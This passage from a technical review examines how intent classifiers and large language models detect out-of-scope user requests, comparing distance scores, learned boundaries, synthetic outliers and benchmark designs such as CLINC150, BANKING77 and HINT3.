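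Researchers often scale all embeddings to length 1 before looking for neighbours, which would make C and D the same point. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors is $2(1-\cos)$, so straight-line distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the data vary in each direction, which can matter a lot. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), it separated ordinary from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance. However, calculating it requires inverting a covariance matrix. For 768 numbers, that matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse when estimated from fewer than 768 examples. Developers can blend it with a matrix that treats all directions alike, which is called shrinkage.

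Any distance score also depends on what is in the reference set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested whether detectors could flag memos as unfamiliar documents. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.555 because memos were among the documents used to train the model and fit the detector. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.937.

### A boundary around each intent

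One distance threshold for every intent may be too strict for varied intents and too loose for uniform ones. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, therefore learn a radius for each intent. They first fine-tune BERT on the known intents and compute the average embedding $c_k$ of each. They then adjust the radius $\Delta_k$ to reduce a loss that, for intent $k$, amounts to

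$$L_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i \big|\, \lVert z_i - c_k \rVert - \Delta_k \,\big|,$$

where $z_i$ are the embeddings of the intent's $N_k$ training examples. An example outside the boundary pushes the radius outwards, and one inside pulls it inwards. The system rejects a request that lies outside every boundary and otherwise chooses the intent with the nearest average. Training the boundaries requires no out-of-scope examples.

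The radius that minimises this loss is the median distance. If five examples lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best radius is 3, which leaves two of the intent's own examples outside. As written, the method would put about half of each intent's training requests outside its boundary. The system can't have rejected that many in the tests, because F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, can't exceed 0.67 when recall is one half, and Zhang and colleagues report 0.89 for the known intents in one test. Either the radii in use were wider than the formula implies, or overlapping boundaries caused many of those requests to be accepted. A developer using the method should measure its false rejection rate instead of assuming that the radii are sensible.

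When they hid half the intents in a banking dataset, F1 for the out-of-scope class was 0.78, compared with 0.41 for softmax confidence. But the softmax baseline used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a badly chosen threshold may explain part of the difference. Their method also draws a ball, which can't follow the stretched shape in the example above because its radius is the same in every direction. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) points out that a larger ball keeps more in-scope requests but also lets in more out-of-scope ones. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, draw boundaries around several clusters instead.

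### Training on artificial outliers

The scores described so far work with a classifier trained only on in-scope requests. Adding a "none of these" class also requires out-of-scope examples, and real ones are scarce.

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, manufacture most of theirs. They take the embeddings $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ of two requests with different intents and mix them:

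$$h_{\text{out}} = \theta h_\beta + (1-\theta) h_\alpha$$

The proportion $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, an equal mix of a "check balance" request at (4, 3) and a "transfer money" request at (0, 5) lies at (2, 4), which need not correspond to any sentence. The hope is that out-of-scope requests close to the supported intents will fall in similar places between them. To cover requests far from those intents, the method adds sentences from unrelated public datasets, such as restaurant reviews and questions about Wikipedia articles.

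They tested this on the 150-intent dataset by Larson and colleagues, keeping a quarter of the intents and treating everything else as out-of-scope. Only about 20% of the test requests were then in-scope, so a classifier that never abstained could get at most about 20% right, and theirs got 19.8%. Adding only the unrelated sentences raised accuracy to 37.6%, adding only the mixed embeddings raised it to 82.0%, and adding both raised it to 88.4%. The mixed embeddings also helped more than the unrelated sentences when three quarters of the intents were in-scope, although the gains were smaller.

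Zhan and colleagues argue that a new assistant may well receive more out-of-scope requests than in-scope ones, since it supports few intents and users don't know what they are. That may be true at launch, but most company assistants presumably receive a much higher share of in-scope requests. A classifier that does well on the launch mixture could therefore turn away too many customers later.

Mixing can also train the classifier to reject genuine requests, as it would if a third intent happened to lie around (2, 4). Zhan and colleagues suspect this is why accuracy on banking requests dropped sharply when they used 5,000 mixed examples in each training step instead of 400. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, also found that too many mixed examples did harm. Their system combines the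 embeddings of two encoders and trains only 1.5 million parameters, compared with 125 million for Zhan's, though it must run both encoders on every request. It still needs a threshold despite the extra class, and rejects any request with a top probability below 0.7, even when "none of these" isn't the top class.

Training on real outliers has a similar limitation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "none of these" examples. It correctly labelled bottles and cans "none of these", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A bank that trains its "none of these" class on questions about sports and weather should expect the same trouble with questions about a mortgage it doesn't offer.

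Developers can also use outliers in training to adjust the energy score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their image classifier with a penalty that applied when a familiar picture's energy was above one limit or an outlier's energy was below another. At the same threshold setting as before, the classifier accepted 3.3% of unfamiliar pictures, down from 33%. They trained on a huge, varied collection of outlier pictures, which few developers of a narrow assistant could match.

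A related method trains a classifier to give every class an equal probability when it receives an outlier. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes when the pictures were altered or came from a different source. A text assistant trained this way could similarly reject supported requests that are worded unusually.

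### Tightening clusters with contrastive training

Contrastive training changes the embeddings so that distance scores have an easier job. It brings requests with the same intent together and pushes those with different intents apart. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, give the usual loss for one example:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

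$z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$ scaled to length 1, $P(i)$ contains the other examples with the same intent, and $A(i)$ contains all the examples that $i$ is compared with. The dot product is the cosine similarity, and a smaller temperature $\tau$ makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a balance request has a similarity of 0.9 to another balance request and 0.5 to a transfer request. The loss is 0.02. If the similarity to the transfer request rises to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.31, so training will push the balance and transfer requests apart. Tighter clusters should leave more empty space and make out-of-scope requests easier to spot. KNN-CL, a variant that Zawbaa and colleagues include in their comparisons, uses nearest neighbours in this training.

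But the loss only involves the known intents, so it doesn't train the encoder to move a request about an unsupported mortgage away from a supported loan intent. It might even pull the two closer if they share the words that identify loans. Uppaal and colleagues cite earlier work in which contrastive training improved detection, especially with little training data. In their own experiments with text from other datasets, it performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Their results for unfamiliar classes within one dataset don't show whether contrastive training helps, because the published figures for the two methods are identical to three decimals on all eight measures, which looks like a copying error.

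### How fine-tuning can damage detection

Uppaal and colleagues mainly tested whether fine-tuning helps detection at all. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with posts from 20 online discussion groups as the in-scope text. They compared the original pre-trained encoder with versions fine-tuned to sort the posts by group, using Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on each.

Before fine-tuning, the encoder was almost perfect at recognising text from other datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the posts, it accepted none of the sentence pairs from a logical inference dataset. After ten passes through the training data, the best of the three fine-tuning methods accepted 24.8% of them. The encoder without fine-tuning also accepted none of the short assistant requests in the dataset by Larson and colleagues, while the fine-tuned versions accepted 19 to 23% using Mahalanobis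 distance.

They explain this by how the embeddings are arranged. Before fine-tuning, all the posts form one tight cluster, and text from elsewhere forms another. The average embeddings of any two discussion groups differ by only about 1.5 degrees. After one pass of fine-tuning, they differ by about 91 degrees, because fine-tuning separates the groups. Unfamiliar text can then fall in the gaps between them.

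Fine-tuning made out-of-scope text from a different source harder to detect, but it helped when the text came from the same source as the in-scope text. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news articles by category and treated some categories as out-of-scope. Before fine-tuning, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.55 with Mahalanobis distance and accepted 94% of the out-of-scope articles. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.88 and cut the accepted share to 47%.

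A detector that flags almost all text from other datasets can also reject in-scope text that is unfamiliar. In another test, where the in-scope text was full-length film reviews, the untouched encoder accepted only 0.4% of sentences from a second film-review dataset, although the same positive and negative labels apply to both.

Developers need to fine-tune the encoder so that it recognises intents accurately. When Uppaal and colleagues kept it fixed and trained only the final layer, accuracy reached at most 61% after 100 passes, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. They recommend stopping early. With one method, the AUROC for the logical-inference pairs fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten. A company could also keep an untouched copy of the encoder to catch far requests and use the fine-tuned one for intents and near requests, which would take roughly twice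 the computation.

### Do these scores measure scope at all?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier's confidence or features don't measure whether an input belongs to a new class. Confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the input produces unusual features. The paper argues that better formulas can't fix this.

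In one of their experiments, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was about 95% accurate, but Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the classifier gave them nearly the same embeddings. In another experiment, a classifier of cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence. Ambiguity can also make known inputs look out of scope. Photographs that contain several known objects get low confidence because more than one label is right, and confidence scores separated them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

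Even when the embeddings contain the right information, a detector may be unable to find it without out-of-scope examples. Suppose an embedding is a single number, distributed normally around 0 for in-scope requests and around 2 for out-of-scope ones, both with a variance of 1. A detector based on a perfect model of the in-scope requests will score each request by its distance from 0, and its AUROC will be 0.86. A detector that also takes into account that out-of-scope values tend to be higher will use the value itself as the score, and its AUROC will be 0.92. Li and colleagues use these two distributions to show that the best model of in-scope data needn't be the best detector. A model of in-scope data alone doesn't give the ratio $g(x)$ from the previous section, which depends on both distributions.

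The same problem appeared in real image classifiers. Using only the most useful directions in the embedding improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the out-of-scope pictures, and the best directions for one kind of picture made detection of others worse.

Their evidence from language is weaker. They tested confidence and energy scores on BART, another language model, which had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs, the scores also accepted at least 95% of pairs based on image captions, but those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so accepting them may be correct. The scores also accepted 83 to 88% of pairs built from Wikipedia questions, which is a more convincing failure because those pairs belong to a different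 task.

The best reply begins with what the detector is for. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued three years earlier that a monitor should reject wrong answers, whatever causes them. They define a model's scope as the inputs it answers correctly:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the right one. A classifier can never be right about a class missing from its list, so every out-of-scope request counts as an error, while an unusual but correctly classified request does not. From this point of view, it is sensible to check whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) adds that most papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs state the goal of catching a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether it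 can recognise a different dataset. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) recommends evaluating both kinds of failure together.

This reply deals well with ambiguous requests and unusual wording. If a classifier can't tell which card problem a customer means, abstaining may be right even though the request is in-scope. It doesn't help with the dog labelled as a truck, because a confident wrong answer is a failure under either definition. It also doesn't give a company the reason for each abstention, which the company needs to choose the right response.

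A score that measures the wrong thing in principle can still be a useful proxy if out-of-scope requests usually look unusual, so its usefulness has to be tested. To estimate how much information such scores miss, Balachandran compared detectors fitted only on in-scope data with a simple classifier trained on both in-scope and out-of-scope examples. The difference in AUROC was close to zero for some far out-of-scope data and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near data. It reached 0.29 for posts from a discussion group about Macintosh hardware, where the best in-scope-only detector scored 0.60 and the classifier scored 0.88. These differences may be underestimates, because the classifier used a different set of features and plain Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings once beat it.

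Results from other fields are less encouraging. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector without out-of-distribution labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of guessing across 264 settings. Results can also differ between models with the same architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 such image classifiers, trained with different methods, and found that accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well detection worked.

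Li and colleagues therefore seem right about what these scores can guarantee, but too pessimistic about their use in narrow assistants, where many out-of-scope requests are easy to tell apart from in-scope ones. Their diagnostic method is also practical for a developer who can collect even a modest number of real out-of-scope requests. The developer trains a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of these requests from in-scope ones, then tests it on requests held back from training. If the classifier fails, the embeddings probably lack the necessary information, and a different encoder or more fine-tuning may help. If it succeeds where energy and distance scores fail, the embeddings contain the information, and it is better to train the detector on out-of-scope examples.

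## How is detection tested, and how well do small classifiers do?

Testing a detector requires out-of-scope requests. Researchers have paid people to write them, removed intents from existing datasets, and collected messages from live chatbots. The same detector can look excellent or poor depending on which requests are used.

### Queries written to order

Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the queries in their 2019 dataset, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 in-scope queries covering 150 intents in ten subject areas, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Workers first wrote what they would say to an artificial assistant about each subject, and the researchers sorted the answers into intents. For more examples, workers rephrased queries or wrote what they would say in a given situation, at $0.20 per task.

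Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes by workers who tried to write a query for one intent but produced something that fitted none of the 150 intents. The rest came from prompts about topics on Quora, Wikipedia and other sites. Only about 69% of these were out-of-scope, so someone who knew all the intents had to check them. No prompt supplied more than four queries, which kept the collection varied.

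Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, which gives 4,500 in-scope test queries in total. There are also 100 out-of-scope queries for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Each worker's in-scope queries all went into the same set, so a classifier couldn't score higher by recognising a worker's habits.

Some labels are wrong. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) points out that "give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled out-of-scope even though the dataset has a weather intent. Three queries about a lost school report card are labeled "report lost card", a banking intent. Such errors matter little when a detector misses half of the out-of-scope queries, but they make small differences between very good detectors hard to interpret.

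### The 2019 results

Larson and colleagues tested seven classifiers with three ways of rejecting queries: an extra "none of these" class, a threshold on the top probability, and a separate detector that runs before the intent classifier. BERT recognised intents best, with these results:

| Rejection method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
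| Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate detector, 250 examples and 1,000 in-scope ones | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate detector, with Wikipedia sentences added as out-of-scope examples | 96.0% | 40.4% |

Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, had the highest recall of any system, 66.0%, when trained with an extra out-of-scope class and 250 out-of-scope examples. Its in-scope accuracy was 90.9%. Halving the in-scope training data while keeping 100 out-of-scope examples raised Rasa's recall from 45.3% to 55.0%. Recall therefore seems to depend on the balance between in-scope and out-of-scope examples as well as the number of out-of-scope ones.

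The threshold results are probably lower than they needed to be. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score over all the intents, counting out-of-scope as one more intent. The validation set had 3,000 in-scope queries and 100 out-of-scope ones. If every query counted equally, a stricter threshold that caught 30 more out-of-scope queries but rejected 31 correctly classified in-scope ones would score lower. If every intent counted equally, the out-of-scope class would have even less weight.

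### Hiding some of the intents

Most intent datasets contain no out-of-scope queries, but researchers can create them by leaving some intents out of training. They train a classifier on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents, then test it on queries from all of them. Queries whose intents were left out of training count as out-of-scope. Researchers usually repeat this with several random selections and average the results.

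BANKING77, a popular dataset for such tests, has 13,083 customer-service queries labeled with 77 banking intents, so most hidden intents are near out-of-scope. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that some of its intents partially overlap. If researchers hide one of two overlapping intents, a detector can be penalized for accepting a query that fits the other. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes published criticism of some of the labels but keeps them to allow comparison with earlier work.

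Results from the three settings are not comparable, because hiding more intents makes more of the test set out-of-scope. The table below shows out-of-scope F1 on BANKING77, which has 40 test queries per intent. The last two columns give results for the adaptive boundaries of Zhang and colleagues and for the later version in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*. The column before them gives the calculated F1 of a system that rejects every request.

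| Intents kept | Out-of-scope share | Reject everything | Adaptive boundaries | Later version |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 75% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Both detectors get their highest out-of-scope scores in the first row, but a system that rejects everything scores about as well there. The out-of-scope score doesn't measure how well a detector recognises the known intents. Both detectors do this, with an average F1 of 0.71 and 0.73, which makes them far more useful than one that rejects everything.

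*Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2024) draws several small boundaries around each intent. It reports larger gains over the older methods when fewer intents are known, and attributes this to the larger number of out-of-scope queries in the test. Its boundaries leave more space for these queries, which helps most when they make up most of the test. On BANKING77 it reached 0.88 with 25% of the intents known and 0.71 with 75%, only slightly better than the table's figures.

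The results also can't be compared with those from 2019. When researchers hide intents in CLINC150, they usually add all 1,200 of its collected out-of-scope queries to the test set, as Zawbaa and colleagues did. With a quarter of the intents known, 80% of the test queries are then out-of-scope, and these include both hidden intents and miscellaneous requests. In the 2019 test by Larson and colleagues, 18% of the queries were out-of-scope, all of them collected rather than drawn from hidden intents, and the reported measure was recall instead of F1.

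### Near requests at a bank

*Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, discussed in the first section, tested near and far requests separately. Its authors, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that developed adaptive boundaries), held out five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents as near requests and used the dataset's collected out-of-scope queries as far ones.

With only five training examples per intent, RoBERTa caught 97.0% of the far requests and 78.4% of the near ones. In-scope accuracy was 83.8% in both tests.

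BERT detected 93.4% of the far out-of-scope requests in this test, compared with 52.3% of the same 1,000 queries in 2019. It had much less training data this time, but only ten intents to tell apart. The researchers also chose the threshold that maximized the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall, so detecting out-of-scope requests counted for half of the score. The higher recall came with lower in-scope accuracy, 75.2% compared with 96.2% on the larger task.

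Results were worse on BANKING77, with 50 intents in scope and 27 hidden. With ten training examples per intent, RoBERTa caught 94.0% of far requests and 79.1% of near ones. Judging from the published precision, it also wrongly rejected about 17% of in-scope requests in the far test and about 34% in the near test.

Out-of-scope recall alone can be misleading. With five examples per intent, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, caught 89.5% of the near out-of-scope requests, more than RoBERTa did. But it gave the right intent for only 20.3% of in-scope requests.

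### How common out-of-scope requests are

In the first banking test, RoBERTa's false rejection rate works out at about 15% with both far and near out-of-scope requests. Its precision, the share of rejections that were correct, was 92.9% with far requests and 78.6% with near ones, mostly because the far test had 1,000 out-of-scope requests to catch and the near test had only 350. With 1,000 near requests and the same recall, precision would have been about 91%.

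If $r$ is out-of-scope recall, $f$ is the false rejection rate and $\pi$ is the share of requests that are out-of-scope, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a detector with 90% recall wrongly rejects 5% of in-scope requests. If it receives 10,000 requests and half are out-of-scope, it catches 4,500 of them and wrongly rejects 250 in-scope ones, so 95% of its rejections are correct. If only one in twenty is out-of-scope, it catches 450 and wrongly rejects 475, so only 49% are correct. The next table gives its precision and F1 for several mixtures.

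| Out-of-scope share | Precision | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 82% | 99% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 18%, as in CLINC150's own test set | 80% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.63 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 |

If a twentieth of requests are out-of-scope, keeping 95% precision at the same recall would require reducing the false rejection rate from 5% to about 0.25%. AUROC, and recall and the false rejection rate at a fixed threshold, don't depend on the proportion of out-of-scope requests, as long as the kinds of request stay the same. A developer can therefore use recall and the false rejection rate from a test to calculate precision for their own traffic, but can't do this from an F1 score alone.

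### Two recent small detectors

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-encoder system from the previous section. One encoder has general training, and the other is also trained on unlabelled assistant queries to give a damaged sentence nearly the same embedding as the original. Both encoders then stay fixed. Small networks reduce each embedding to 256 numbers, and a final network uses all 512 to choose a known intent or "none of these".

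DROID uses mixed embeddings and questions from a reading-comprehension dataset as out-of-scope training examples, typically 500 of each per pass through the data. Like the earlier system, it has a rejection threshold of 0.7 and few trainable parameters, about 1.56 million.

On BANKING77, DROID's out-of-scope F1 was 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91 with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents known. The best older scores in its comparison were 0.87, 0.82 and 0.69. However, Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to every test set, including BANKING77's. The older scores are identical to those in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, whose BANKING77 test didn't contain these queries.

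The 1,200 added out-of-scope queries could raise a detector's F1 substantially even if the detector is no better. With 75% of the intents known, the older test has 760 out-of-scope queries, and the best older detector has an F1 of 0.69. If it makes both kinds of error equally often, it misses about 233 out-of-scope queries and wrongly rejects about 233 in-scope ones. If it also caught all 1,200 added queries, its F1 would rise to 0.88, and DROID's lead would shrink from 22 percentage points to about 3.

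DROID's results on known intents are more convincing, because extra out-of-scope queries can only lower those scores. With a quarter of the intents known, its F1 for known intents was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best older method. With three quarters known, the lead was only about 3 points. Adapting the second encoder seems important. In a separate comparison with a quarter of the intents known, replacing the adapted encoder with a generic one cut F1 for known intents from 0.91 to 0.66.

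The paper gives two accounts of how its threshold of 0.7 was chosen. In the first, the validation set contained only in-scope queries, and the threshold with the highest accuracy was chosen. That can't have led to 0.7, because rejecting an in-scope query never improves accuracy. In the second, the validation set also contained 221 unrelated questions. This makes more sense, but it means that the threshold depends on far out-of-scope examples.

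Xu and colleagues separate rejection from intent classification. Their detector uses MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, without any further training. It divides each intent's training examples into two clusters and gives each cluster the radius

$$\text{radius} = \mu + \lambda\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the examples' distances from the centre. It accepts a request that falls within at least one cluster's radius. Larger models, with 135 million parameters each, then choose the subject area and the intent.

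If the distances in a cluster average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, then $\lambda = 1$ gives a radius of 5 and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 4.5. A request at a distance of 4.8 is in-scope with $\lambda = 1$ but out-of-scope with $\lambda = 0.5$, unless another cluster accepts it. Xu and colleagues used 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other datasets. They set the value using some out-of-scope examples, so the method needs a few of these even though the clusters come from in-scope queries.

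The new system's out-of-scope F1 in the three settings was 0.94, 0.88 and 0.86 on BANKING77, and 0.95, 0.92 and 0.87 on CLINC150. But with 75% of CLINC150's intents known, its F1 for known intents was only 0.66, compared with 0.88 for the later version of adaptive boundaries. Its overall accuracy was also lower, at 80% against 87%, so a company switching to it would misclassify more requests overall.

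Xu and colleagues blame the models that choose the intent and suggest using better ones. The boundaries may also be responsible. If distances were normally distributed, $\lambda = 0.5$ would put about 31% of a cluster's own training examples outside its radius, although other clusters might accept some of them. The false rejection rate would settle this, but the paper reports only F1 and accuracy.

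The comparison has other problems. Nearly all the older scores match those in the earlier paper, but Xu and colleagues divided the data differently. They also average the F1 scores of the known intents, whereas the earlier paper averages precision and recall separately and calculates F1 from those averages. If one intent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has the reverse, the first method gives 0.67 and the second gives 0.75. The older detectors therefore have a small advantage on known intents, but it probably doesn't explain a gap of 22 points.

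A larger encoder doesn't necessarily produce better embeddings for detecting out-of-scope inputs. With a quarter of the intents known, out-of-scope F1 on a dataset of programming questions fell from 0.94 to 0.45 when Xu and colleagues replaced MiniLM with a 135-million-parameter model.

### Messages from live chatbots

The queries in CLINC150 come from people imagining an assistant. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) instead used the first messages that real users sent to three chatbots over 15 days. One sold mattresses, another sold fitness supplements, and the third supported an online gaming service.

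| Chatbot | Intents | Training queries | In-scope test messages | Out-of-scope test messages | Out-of-scope share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mattresses | 21 | 328 | 231 | 166 | 42% |
| Supplements | 28 | 600 | 452 | 539 | 54% |
| Gaming | 59 | 471 | 275 | 708 | 72% |

Two of the three bots therefore received more out-of-scope than in-scope messages. This supports the view of Zhan and colleagues, questioned in the previous section, that such a mixture is realistic. But these are only opening messages, and users may stay closer to the supported topics once they know what a bot does. The annotators also labelled any message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out-of-scope, even if the bot supported the request.

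Many of the out-of-scope messages are about the company's business. One user asked the mattress shop, "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" The developers had written no intent for a pandemic, and all four commercial and open-source chatbot platforms in the test matched the question to the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a postcode.

The platforms and a BERT classifier also made many errors on in-scope messages. Even with a threshold so low that they rejected very little, the best in-scope accuracy was 74% for mattresses, 84% for supplements and 67% for gaming. By comparison, BERT's accuracy on CLINC150 was 97%. Real users' spelling and slang probably explain part of the difference, but the training sets are also much smaller, with about 8 to 21 examples per intent instead of 100. Annotators agreed on only 73 to 80% of the labels, partly because the boundaries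 between intents were unclear.

The best overall accuracy on each dataset was in the low 70s. For the gaming bot, a classifier that rejected every message would be right 72% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure there.

In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested a detector used in IBM's platform for building virtual assistants. It lowers the classifier's confidence when a query is far from the training examples. On average across all the test sets, it caught 79.3% of out-of-scope queries, with an AUROC of 0.93. On the three HINT3 sets, where the researchers also hid some intents, it caught 54.9%, with an AUROC of 0.83. In-scope accuracy also fell, from 86.4% to 69.4%, so a more lenient threshold doesn't explain the lower recall.

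### Conditions that flatter a detector

A detector can also do well because its training examples resemble the test queries. Qian and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra out-of-scope class, using queries from hidden intents as examples. It caught 92.8% of new queries with those intents, but only 32.7% of other out-of-scope queries. Most of the others were far out-of-scope queries, which are usually easier to detect, though they also included real messages from HINT3. The classifier had apparently learned the hidden intents just as it would supported ones. IBM's detector caught 80.8% of the queries with hidden intents and 71.4% of the others.

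A test overstates a detector's performance most when its out-of-scope queries are of the same kinds that the developers used for training or for setting the threshold. Using mostly requests that are far from the system's scope also raises scores. RoBERTa's recall was 97% on such requests and 78% on nearer ones. A large share of out-of-scope requests raises precision and F1 even if recall and the false rejection rate stay the same, and if the share is large enough, a detector that rejects everything scores well. The two newest detectors benefit from at least some of these conditions, so their scores of 0.9 and above don't show that they would work that well at a bank.

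A bank can get a better estimate by collecting unsupported banking requests from its own logs and keeping them out of training and threshold setting. It should then measure recall on these requests and the false rejection rate on real in-scope requests. With 100 independent unsupported banking requests, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from the 97% the same detector might achieve on questions about sports.

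## Do large general models reject out-of-scope requests better than small trained classifiers?

A general model has learned about many subjects from its training text. If its prompt lists a bank's card intents, it may be able to tell that a mortgage question fits none of them, even without examples of card or mortgage questions.

Early general models were much worse than small trained classifiers at rejecting out-of-scope requests. Recent ones often catch more of these requests than a small classifier with default settings. But a small classifier probably still does at least as well when developers have plenty of labelled requests and choose its rejection threshold carefully.

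### Putting the intent list in a prompt

*Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical prompt, which describes the task, lists the supported intents and asks the model to reply with one of them or "unknown". A longer version adds a few example requests after each intent.

Because the model replies in free text, it can also give an answer that isn't on the list. When Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT all 150 CLINC150 intents, about 8.5% of its replies were neither a supported intent nor "unknown". Asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, it replied "math". Wang and colleagues count such replies as failures, but software could treat any unlisted label as a rejection. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) avoid the problem by presenting each intent as a software tool, adding a "fallback" tool, and requiring the model to call one of them.

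The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model rejects requests. In one of Wang's tests, Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, caught 49% of out-of-scope requests with the original prompt. Asking it to give a reason before its answer reduced this to 42%, and asking it to name the new intent reduced it to 28%.

### ChatGPT against trained encoders

Wang and colleagues compared a March 2023 version of ChatGPT with three small, contrastively trained encoders. They hid some of the intents in CLINC150 and BANKING77. They trained the encoders on labelled requests for the remaining intents but gave ChatGPT only the names of those intents.

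With half of CLINC150's intents hidden, ChatGPT caught 37% of out-of-scope requests and the encoders caught 80 to 92%. On BANKING77, where the hidden intents are closer to the supported ones, ChatGPT caught 22% and the encoders 67 to 85%.

The published recall and F1 imply that ChatGPT wrongly rejected about 8% of in-scope requests on CLINC150. The encoder that caught 92% of out-of-scope requests also wrongly rejected about 8% of in-scope ones. A more lenient setting therefore doesn't explain this gap, and the encoder was much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

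ChatGPT did much better when the list of supported intents was short. In a further test, apparently on the banking data, Wang and colleagues varied the number of supported intents and the number of examples in the prompt, with 20 hidden intents each time. The table shows out-of-scope recall for ChatGPT and, in the last column, for one of the trained encoders.

| Supported intents | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, 1 example per intent | ChatGPT, 5 examples per intent | Trained encoder |
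|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 73% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 52% | 77% | 80% | 89% |
| 20 | 49% | 62% | 66% | 88% |
| 30 | 31% | 54% | 48% | 78% |
| 40 | 32% | 46% | 33% | 77% |

With five intents and five examples of each, ChatGPT was about as good as the encoder. With 40 intents, it caught less than half as many out-of-scope requests. A longer list gives the model more chances to find an intent that seems close enough. For instance, it assigned an out-of-scope question about whether a top-up had been cancelled to an intent about charges for topping up by bank transfer.

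Examples helped with recognising intents but not always with rejecting out-of-scope requests. With 40 intents, increasing the examples per intent from one to five raised in-scope accuracy from 77% to 87% but lowered out-of-scope recall from 46% to 33%. More examples may make it more likely that an out-of-scope request resembles one of them.

GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT, was better at recognising intents but rejected out-of-scope requests at about the same rate. With 20 intents and no examples, GPT-4's in-scope accuracy was 88% and ChatGPT's was 75%, but GPT-4 caught 50% of out-of-scope requests and ChatGPT caught 49%.

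### Live chatbots and broad intents

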